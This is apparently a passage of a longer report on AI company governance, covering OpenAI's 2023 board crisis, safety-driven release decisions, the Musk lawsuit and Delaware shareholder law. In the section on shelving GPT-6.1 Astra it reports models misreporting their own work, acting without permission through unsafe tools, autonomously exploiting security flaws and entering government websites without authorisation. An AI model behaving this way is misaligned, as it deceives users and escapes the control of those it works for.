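At the start of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The nonprofit controlled the business, so any four directors could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, without asking investors. The three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to reach four.

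The directors' reasons for removing Altman mostly concerned his honesty. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

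Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. In one case described in Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), he told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. These complaints bear on safety because directors cannot oversee a company that misinforms them, but the directors did not publicly ask OpenAI to hold back any release.

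On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call around noon and removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and named Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, its largest investor, heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. That day, investors pressed for Altman's return. According to Sutskever, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the idea soon failed.

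On Sunday 19 November, Altman negotiated at OpenAI's office without success. The board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

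**On Tuesday 21 November**, late in the evening in California, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

The directors kept their legal power even after Sutskever changed sides, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the four remaining board seats. If they had refused to give way, they would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while Altman's team continued its work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was not controlled by a charity. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that this was worse than taking Altman back.

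### Whether the structure failed or the board misused it

People who think the structure failed point to Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that OpenAI had been a "Microsoft satellite" since Microsoft's first investment in 2019, and that the episode exposed this. Microsoft had no vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer every employee a new job.

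The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value at the start of the year. They would probably have lost that sale if Altman had stayed away. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that AI companies' structures weaken shareholders, but that the people and companies around a private developer may threaten its mission more than shareholders do. The events at OpenAI fit this argument well, since no shareholder vote or lawsuit brought Altman back.

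Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion about private control in general. In an Economist article that TIME quotes, they wrote that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when immense profits are at stake. They were on the losing side, so they had a reason to blame the structure, but few people know better how it worked.

Those who blame the directors say any board that acted as this one did would have lost. The directors gave staff one vague sentence of explanation, didn't prepare Microsoft and chose an interim chief executive who soon supported Altman. Sutskever's deposition supports this criticism. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

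The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or finances. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. OpenAI has not published the full report, and the board that commissioned it owed its position to the settlement that brought Altman back.

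The dismissal might have lasted if the board had prepared better. Hagey reports that the directors kept quiet about their evidence partly to protect Murati, who had supplied much of it. If she had been willing to defend the decision openly, some staff might have accepted it. But a board that wanted to stop a profitable release would also have to convince employees who had valuable stock and offers from competitors. OpenAI's structure gave directors the right to decide but no leverage over the people who would carry out the decision.

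The case is weaker evidence on whether overseers will give up money for safety. The directors accepted a large commercial risk, but they seem to have underestimated it. Their successors cannot make that mistake, because three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within a week.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that management accepted both requests without argument. These requests are the clearest evidence that the committee has affected releases, but they don't show what would happen if management refused.

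### Who decided when companies gave up revenue

AI developers have made several decisions that probably cost them money. The table lists who publicly made or explained each one.

| Decision | Who made or explained it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first version of Claude for research, 2022 | Anthropic's management | A chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's contract terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Most of its defence business |
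| OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model, August 2026 | OpenAI | Probably some weeks of sales |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Time on later models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Sales planned from October |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But in internal tests, researchers found that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without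 asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools that might be unsafe.

Jain explained the decision publicly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her comment appears in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report that credits researchers with raising the concerns. Neither Zeff nor Beaumont describes any role for the board. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without any outside authority.

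Management probably made the decision, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the company's leaders the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough, which the board may review and reverse. When managers decide against a release themselves, the board has nothing to reverse. The committee's questions might have influenced Jain's team, or the team might have expected the committee to object, but OpenAI has not said that either happened.

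The shelving also cost OpenAI only the extra sales that a somewhat better model would have brought in over a few weeks. The company already had a new model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

It also had commercial reasons to wait, because businesses that pay for an AI agent don't want one that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under new pressure over the misuse of their models.

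The August pause followed a similar course. OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra because the model might find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in TIME that the company had also moved resources to safety by 18 August. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the pause, with stronger protections and a "Critical" rating, meaning it could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

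In late September OpenAI paused training again after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation hurts its competitive position, and that it argues a developer which holds back alone can lose ground to others. If OpenAI's managers believe this, they may become unwilling to pause once a rival gets ahead. A board would then have to decide whether to hold back a model that management wanted to release.

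Anthropic also appears to have made two decisions that may have hurt it commercially without the involvement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. That choice may have been expensive, because ChatGPT came out that November and took most of the early market, but Anthropic made it a year before announcing the trust. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei negotiated and refused, and the public accounts describe no role for the trust in the refusal.

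There is no well-known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. The company must notify the trust of actions that could significantly change the business, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, so the trust has had chances to object. The trustees may have objected privately, or they may have agreed with management every time. Agreement would be unsurprising, since the founders wrote the trust's purpose and chose its first members. But trustees who share the founders' views will add little protection when the founders are wrong.

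### Disbanded safety teams and loosened commitments

OpenAI's board has also let management reduce or reorganise safety work without any public objection. In July 2023 the company created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had then secured. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

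The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. In February 2026, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University treats the team's closure and the absence of the word "safely" from the charity's mission statement as a sign that OpenAI is putting profits above product safety. The most recent report concerns the Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI disputes it.

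The number of closed teams is a poor measure of safety work, because a company may move a closed team's members to groups that build products, where they might have more influence or less. Better measures would be the number of people working on safety, their computing power and their right to delay a release, but OpenAI does not publish these regularly. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised, and the board did not publicly insist that the company keep its promise. This is stronger evidence than the closing of teams, because the promise was specific and the team's work depended on it.

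Some companies have also weakened their written commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its safety measures, but it published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025.

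Anthropic's change was larger. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The previous version required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a formal opportunity to object to the company's most important retreat from its safety promises, at about the time they gained the right to choose most of the board. They have not said publicly that they objected.

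Overseers who don't stop their company have not necessarily given in to commercial pressure. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer would only let less careful ones lead, and a trustee might sincerely agree. But this argument applies to almost any costly precaution that rivals have not taken, so overseers who always accept it will never stop their company unless its rivals stop too.

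### What a comparison of three companies can show

Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute is the most direct attempt to find out whether legal structure affects conduct. It compares the legal forms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what each company has done. Because OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, Lévesque can also compare its conduct under different forms.

The comparison found that structure alone does not make companies keep to their public missions. In *Coming Soon*, which announces the report, Lévesque (2026) adds that structures meant to balance commercial and public goals "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that stock market listings make the pressure worse. This pressure comes from the cost of building AI. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

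A few clear failures are enough to show that structure does not guarantee good conduct, but it is harder to show that structure has no effect. OpenAI changed its legal form while it was growing quickly and facing more rivals, so any of these changes could explain its later behaviour. All three companies also compete for the same customers and staff, which would make them behave alike even if their structures encouraged different behaviour.

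Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also suggests that commercial interests don't always prevail. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* uses such disputes to argue that a company's structure may affect how it weighs profit, safety and national security, but the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders may explain the refusal just as well.

With so few companies, a study could easily miss even a large effect. Suppose that an ordinary company chooses safety over revenue in 20% of serious conflicts, and that a special structure raises this to 40%. The chance that a company chooses revenue in all of five independent conflicts is then

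ordinary company: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

company with a special structure: 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If a company with the special structure chose revenue in five conflicts in a row, that would therefore be some evidence against the structure, but not proof that it had failed. To detect this difference reliably, a study would need about 80 conflicts under each kind of structure. Nobody has listed 80 across the whole industry, and the conflicts at a single company are not independent, because the same people decide them.

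The report's strongest finding is therefore that nobody should rely on legal form alone. Legal structures have often given way to financial pressure, but the evidence does not show that they cannot withstand it, because outsiders don't know how often commercial interests would have prevailed without them.

### What companies owned by foundations show

Denmark has far more experience of charitable control than the AI industry. Foundations with no owners of their own control many of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. These foundations, which economists call industrial foundations, usually have both a business purpose, such as keeping the company strong, and a charitable one, such as funding research.

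Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that, among companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange, those owned by foundations did no worse than the others. Economic theory suggests they would do badly, because nobody with a personal claim on the profits supervises the managers. The finding is evidence against the view that a charity's control must ruin a business.

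Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, had less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Christa Børsting and Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that foundation-owned companies had better reputations and treated their employees better, for example by paying them more.

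These are correlations. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful, so some of the differences may have existed before the foundation took control. None of the studies measured whether a foundation stopped its company from selling a profitable product because it might harm the public.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) is the study most directly relevant to OpenAI. It covers 113 Danish companies and measures the "managerial distance" between each company and the foundation that owns it, which is greater when, for example, the two boards have different members. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors who are less involved in running a company judge it more objectively. The OpenAI Foundation has little of this distance because its board overlaps with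 the company's. The study measured profits rather than safety, but people who must judge whether a model is safe to release need objectivity at least as much.

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk has used its votes to overrule experienced directors, but it did so to make the company more competitive. It owns about 28% of the stock, close to the stake the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025, and casts about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, the foundation wanted to change the company's board faster and further than the board did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company.

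In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation loosened its charter to suit the business. The change let it own a smaller part of the brewer and still keep most of the votes, so Carlsberg could issue shares for acquisitions. As at OpenAI, the charity gave up part of its financial interest so that the company could grow. But Carlsberg's foundation kept its majority of the votes, and most people don't see a brewer's growth as a threat to humanity.

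The Danish evidence is most relevant to whether a company controlled by a charity can survive. It suggests that a charity can control a large company for decades without making it inefficient, even with outside shareholders. But most of these Danish companies pay for their investments from steady profits and do not depend on suppliers of computing power or on new funds every year. Their foundations are also meant to preserve the company, and they have little experience of acting against its success. OpenAI's charity might have to slow its company down or help a competitor win.

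### What would settle the question

A single well-documented veto would show that overseers can hold back a profitable model. For the veto to count as evidence, management would have to recommend release in writing before the committee decided, with an estimate of what a delay would cost. The committee would then have to refuse and keep refusing for months while a rival sold something similar. It would also matter whether the directors who refused kept their seats and whether the staff stayed.

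If four of Anthropic's directors overruled Dario Amodei on a release, that would be just as informative. Evidence that overseers give in to commercial pressure might come from a case where a committee approved a model despite written warnings from safety staff, and the model then caused serious harm. If the minutes showed that the directors understood the warnings but approved the model because they feared losing customers, their formal powers would have failed in the kind of case they were meant for.

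To learn whether legal structure makes the difference, researchers would need to see several companies face the same choice. Suppose an outside group found the same dangerous flaw in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shortly before release. Each company could record what its managers recommended, what its overseers decided and how long any delay lasted, and publish the record a year later. If overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic overruled managers who wanted to release, while Google and Meta released their models, that would be good evidence that special legal structures matter. If managers at all four companies chose to wait, researchers still wouldn't know whether the overseers would have overruled a decision to release.

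## What donors, founders and shareholders can enforce in court

If a company's overseers do not defend its mission, other people can sue to defend it only if they have standing, the right to bring that particular claim. Few of the people who care about an AI developer's mission have standing. Founders, for example, do not have it merely because they started the organisation.

### Why donors usually cannot sue a charity

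In American law, people who give money to a charity normally give up control of the money. If the charity later misuses it, the attorney general may sue, but the donor usually cannot. Connecticut's highest court applied this rule strictly in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given the university money for nursing scholarships, and the university then closed its nursing school. The court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved that right when it made the gift.

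The rule is meant to keep charities from spending much of their donors' money on lawyers. A large charity may have thousands of donors who disagree about what it should do, and without the rule any of them could sue. But if the attorney general is too busy to act, or doesn't want to fight a large local employer, there may be no one to enforce the charity's promises.

Courts and legislatures have made several exceptions, including one for the charity's own directors. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority for abandoning the kind of medicine the college existed to teach. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who sues and then loses her seat may continue the case. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules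 instead. Even so, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the Foundation's only directors who don't also sit on the company's board, probably have a better claim to sue than any outsider. If their nine colleagues outvoted them, the two could still ask a court whether the decision betrayed the charity's purpose.

Donors can also write conditions into a gift. In 2005, a California appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a $1 million gift because the gift agreement set terms for a professorship and named another university to receive the money if UCLA did not meet them. A donor to an AI charity could ask for similar terms, such as the return of the gift if the charity gives up control of its company.

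Some courts make an exception for people with a special interest in a charity, usually members of a small group it was set up to help. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed elderly women who were eligible for a charitable home to challenge its closure. OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, which is too broad a group for anyone to easily claim a special interest.

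California also lets its attorney general authorise a private person to sue a charity on the public's behalf. The attorney general can refuse, so this helps critics when the state lacks the staff or money to sue, but not when the attorney general disagrees with them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk came closer than any other donor to getting a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He gave about $38 million, more than a quarter of all donations to the nonprofit, and left its board in 2018. He sued in California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and refiled in federal court that August. Former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting his argument.

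Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using money for something other than the charitable purpose it was given for. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had kept gains they had no right to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

To get around the rule against suits by donors, Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a set of understandings attached to his donation (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). If those understandings created a charitable trust, Musk would be the person who set it up, and many states let that person enforce it. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she later let the claims go to a jury.

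*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes Musk's case as a $150 billion lawsuit. That is almost 4,000 times what Musk gave, and more than the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth at the restructuring. A claim this large makes sense only as a demand for the profits from the alleged wrongdoing. In a charitable trust case, a court would normally send the recovered money to the charity, not the donor.

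OpenAI argued that it needed its for-profit arm to pay for its research. It also said that Musk had sued too late and had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Under the "unclean hands" rule, a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the matter in dispute.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and such limits generally run from when the plaintiff learned, or should have learned, of the wrong. By August 2021, three years before Musk filed, OpenAI's for-profit arm was two years old and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Musk had also written on Twitter in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which makes it hard to believe that he learned of the problem only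 later.

The jury was advisory because Musk sought remedies that judges traditionally decide. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding and immediately dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that she promised a short written ruling.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge told him she would dismiss an appeal "on the spot". This must be a misunderstanding, since a higher court would hear the appeal. Fortune's longer quotation (2026) shows that she was explaining why she had been ready to dismiss the claims themselves, and that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeal judges rarely overturn well-supported findings of fact, so Musk would probably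 need to show a legal error, such as a wrong instruction about when the three years began.

The verdict decided only that Musk was too late. The table shows what the jury left open.

| Question | Outcome in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |
| Did his gifts create a charitable trust? | Undecided |
| Did OpenAI's leaders break such a trust or enrich themselves unjustly? | Undecided |
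| Did Microsoft help them? | Undecided, though the judge dismissed the claim |
| Did Musk's own conduct bar his claims? | Undecided |

The case therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept to its mission, nor does it show that a donor can enforce a charity's general purpose. The time limit stopped only Musk. California's attorney general, for example, generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

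The three-year limit can expire before donors can show that they have been harmed. If Musk had sued in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in full control and that nobody had yet lost anything. By the time the consequences were plain, he had missed the deadline. A donor with a claim over the October 2025 restructuring risks losing it by waiting to see how the restructuring turns out, because the same limit could expire in October 2028.

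Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public interest. He owned a competing AI company that had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, and he stood to benefit if a court weakened OpenAI. This doesn't make his legal arguments wrong. Few people can afford years of litigation against OpenAI, though, and those who can are likely to be rich enough to have interests in the industry.

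### What a PBC's shareholders would have to prove

Donors give money to charities, not to companies, so at Anthropic, and at the OpenAI company below the Foundation, any private claim has to come from shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct, so the public has no right to challenge how they strike that balance.

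The statute also protects directors from most complaints by shareholders. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties to shareholders and the company if it meets three conditions:

- the directors informed themselves before deciding;
- they had no personal conflict of interest;
- the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want three more months to test a model, but its sales staff want to release it now. The directors read both sides' reports, discuss them and vote for release, and the model causes serious harm. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, because a sensible person could have made the same choice with the same information. If the directors had refused to read the safety report, or had voted to skip every test so that the company could announce the model at a conference, the shareholder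 would have a much better case.

Plaintiffs could probably overcome this protection most easily by showing that a director had a conflict of interest. Owning stock in the PBC does not by itself create a conflict, but that exemption does not cover stock in other companies. If a director of OpenAI's PBC owned a large stake in a chip supplier and voted for a release that would raise the supplier's sales, a plaintiff could argue that the director was not disinterested.

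A shareholder who wins may still get no money from the directors. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the statute, failing to balance competing interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. The realistic remedy is therefore usually an order to stop or reconsider the decision. Such an order could delay a release, but would do little good once a dangerous model had been copied around the world.

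It is also hard to prove how well a company is serving humanity. A PBC must report to shareholders at least every two years on its progress towards its public benefit, but its own board chooses the objectives and the standards. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware lets a company require an outside standard or certification in its certificate of incorporation, which would give a court something firmer to consider than the board's own opinion.

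### How much stock a lawsuit takes

According to Open Casebook, shareholders of an ordinary Delaware company can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, however few shares they own. Delaware added a minimum shareholding for suits over a PBC's duty to balance. The older text, preserved in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a small shareholder might have tried to avoid the minimum by suing directly. The current text covers every type of action.

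If the company has *N* shares outstanding and they trade at a price of *P*, then in a listed company

shares needed = the smaller of 0.02*N* and $2,000,000 / *P*.

In a private company, only the 2% test applies. The offer price for Anthropic's shares was $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced, so

$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,097 shares.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price, so 2% would have cost about $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much. The table shows how much difference a listing makes.

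| Company | Approximate value | Smallest holding for a balancing suit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, private, May 2026 | $850 billion | $17 billion |

Shareholders can combine their holdings. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough to sue. The statute uses the market value on the day the suit begins, so the number of shares required rises as the price falls. It is about 22,200 at $90 a share, but would be about 48,200 if an accident cut the price to $41.50, half the offer price. A group that expects to sue after bad news should therefore own more shares than it would need at the current price.

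Some employees probably own enough shares to sue alone. Anthropic's finance chief still held about 2 million shares, worth about $180 million, after selling others at $90 to $92 each on 27 November, according to his disclosure, *Form 4* (Rao, 2026). Some of the remaining shares were restricted units, which might not count towards the minimum needed to sue.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, apparently cannot bring a balancing suit. Its single Class T share, which according to Anthropic has no economic rights, is far less than 2% of the stock and could hardly have a market value of $2 million. The trustees could buy ordinary shares, but then they would no longer be financially disinterested. The trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, which is usually faster than suing them, but it can't ask a court to reverse what they have already done.

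The statute also keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits. A plaintiff must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an investor who buys 24,100 shares after a reckless release cannot sue over it. Similarly, investors who first bought in the November offering cannot bring a derivative suit over Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to stop training when safeguards were not ready. A plaintiff must also usually ask the board to bring the claim first, or show that asking would be pointless because too many directors have conflicts. That may be hard to show at Anthropic, because the trust chose most of the directors for their independence.

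A company's certificate of incorporation can add obstacles, for instance by requiring shareholders to sue in Delaware. It can also help plaintiffs by treating directors' failure to balance competing interests as a breach of loyalty, so that directors might have to pay damages.

### Whether shareholders would sue only for profit

Only shareholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit against its mission. Critics say this leaves enforcement to the people with the least reason to care about the public. But under the statute, a shareholder's motive for suing doesn't matter, and a shareholder can complain that directors gave the mission too little weight as easily as that they gave profit too little.

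Suits about profit are easier to fund than suits about the mission. Lawyers in shareholder cases usually work for a share of what they recover, and an order to test a model for longer brings in no money. A plaintiff who cares about the mission would need a donor to pay the lawyers. Buying the stock is a smaller obstacle, because a charity that bought $2 million of it could sell it after the case, at a gain or a loss. According to ABC News, Anthropic has promised 5% or more of its stock to a fund for the public benefit, and the founders plan to give away most of theirs. If independent charities received even a tiny part of these shares, they could meet the ownership threshold many times over.

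A mission-minded shareholder could bring a balancing suit against Anthropic, but would probably lose unless the directors had ignored evidence or had a conflict. No Delaware court has held, in any well-known judgment, that a PBC's directors failed to balance. The lack of such a judgment is weak evidence of how a case against an AI company would end, because few PBCs are listed and the others are much smaller. ABC News gives the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems as examples.

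Shareholder suits to protect profits can also improve safety when an accident would be expensive for the company. In 2015, Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria made people ill and killed three. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint gave good reason to think the board had no system for monitoring the most important risk in its business. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 they settled it for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

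Shareholders could bring the same claim against a leading AI developer's board if the board had never asked for reports on dangerous models. The claim enforces directors' general duty to oversee the company, so a shareholder should be able to bring it without owning 2% of the company or $2 million in stock, even at a PBC. But it works only against boards that did not monitor a risk at all, so a board that monitored the risk and decided to take it would not be liable under this claim.

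Shareholders of an ordinary company cannot sue simply because it harms the public. James McRitchie, who owned Meta stock, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the damage their decisions did to the rest of the economy. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. SpaceX shareholders may find it harder to bring even a conventional claim. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies bar derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, by owners of less than 3% of the stock. At SpaceX's value of $1.25 trillion in February 2026, a 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

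### How the law could give others a claim

Delaware could let a company name someone other than a shareholder to enforce its mission. The model law that many other states used to write their benefit corporation statutes already does this. Under the model law, any director, shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or anyone the company names in its articles or bylaws can sue. If Delaware adopted that last provision, Anthropic could name the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could name a body that does not share directors with the company.

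A company can also give a guardian rights by contract, without waiting for new legislation. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board sued Unilever over the sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. A judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled months later. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. So a guardian with contractual rights will sometimes use them against the owner, though not always in time to prevent the decision it objects to.

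In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter present Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Fortune, drawing on their paper, counts only three companies that have ever had mission guardians able to override investors, one of which "ended in spectacular failure". A guardian who cannot be removed may pursue personal causes at the company's expense. That risk is a good reason to let guardians sue only over certain matters, such as decisions about dangerous models, but it does not justify leaving no one to enforce the mission.

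For charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, a legislature could follow England, where people with an interest in a charity may sue it over its administration if the national regulator (the Charity Commission) or a High Court judge gives permission. An American version could let a judge authorise a suit when an attorney general declined to act. The judge could refuse competitors and people with weak cases, which would meet the main objection to letting anyone sue. The legislature would have to define who had an interest in a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, perhaps by including former directors, large donors and organisations with expertise in AI safety.

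Letting more people sue would achieve little under Delaware's present standard, because a plaintiff would still lose to any board that was informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a reasonable person might approve. For the most dangerous decisions, the law could require directors to show that they had followed a written safety standard. Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and such a standard would provide some. A judge could check whether the company had completed the tests it promised without deciding how much risk humanity should accept.

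## What attorneys general and federal agencies can compel

Public officials can act against an AI developer without owning its stock or donating to it. They can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and some can ask a court to change how a company works or who runs it. Only charity law lets them enforce a developer's mission itself, so they can do that only at OpenAI.

### The state's powers over a charity

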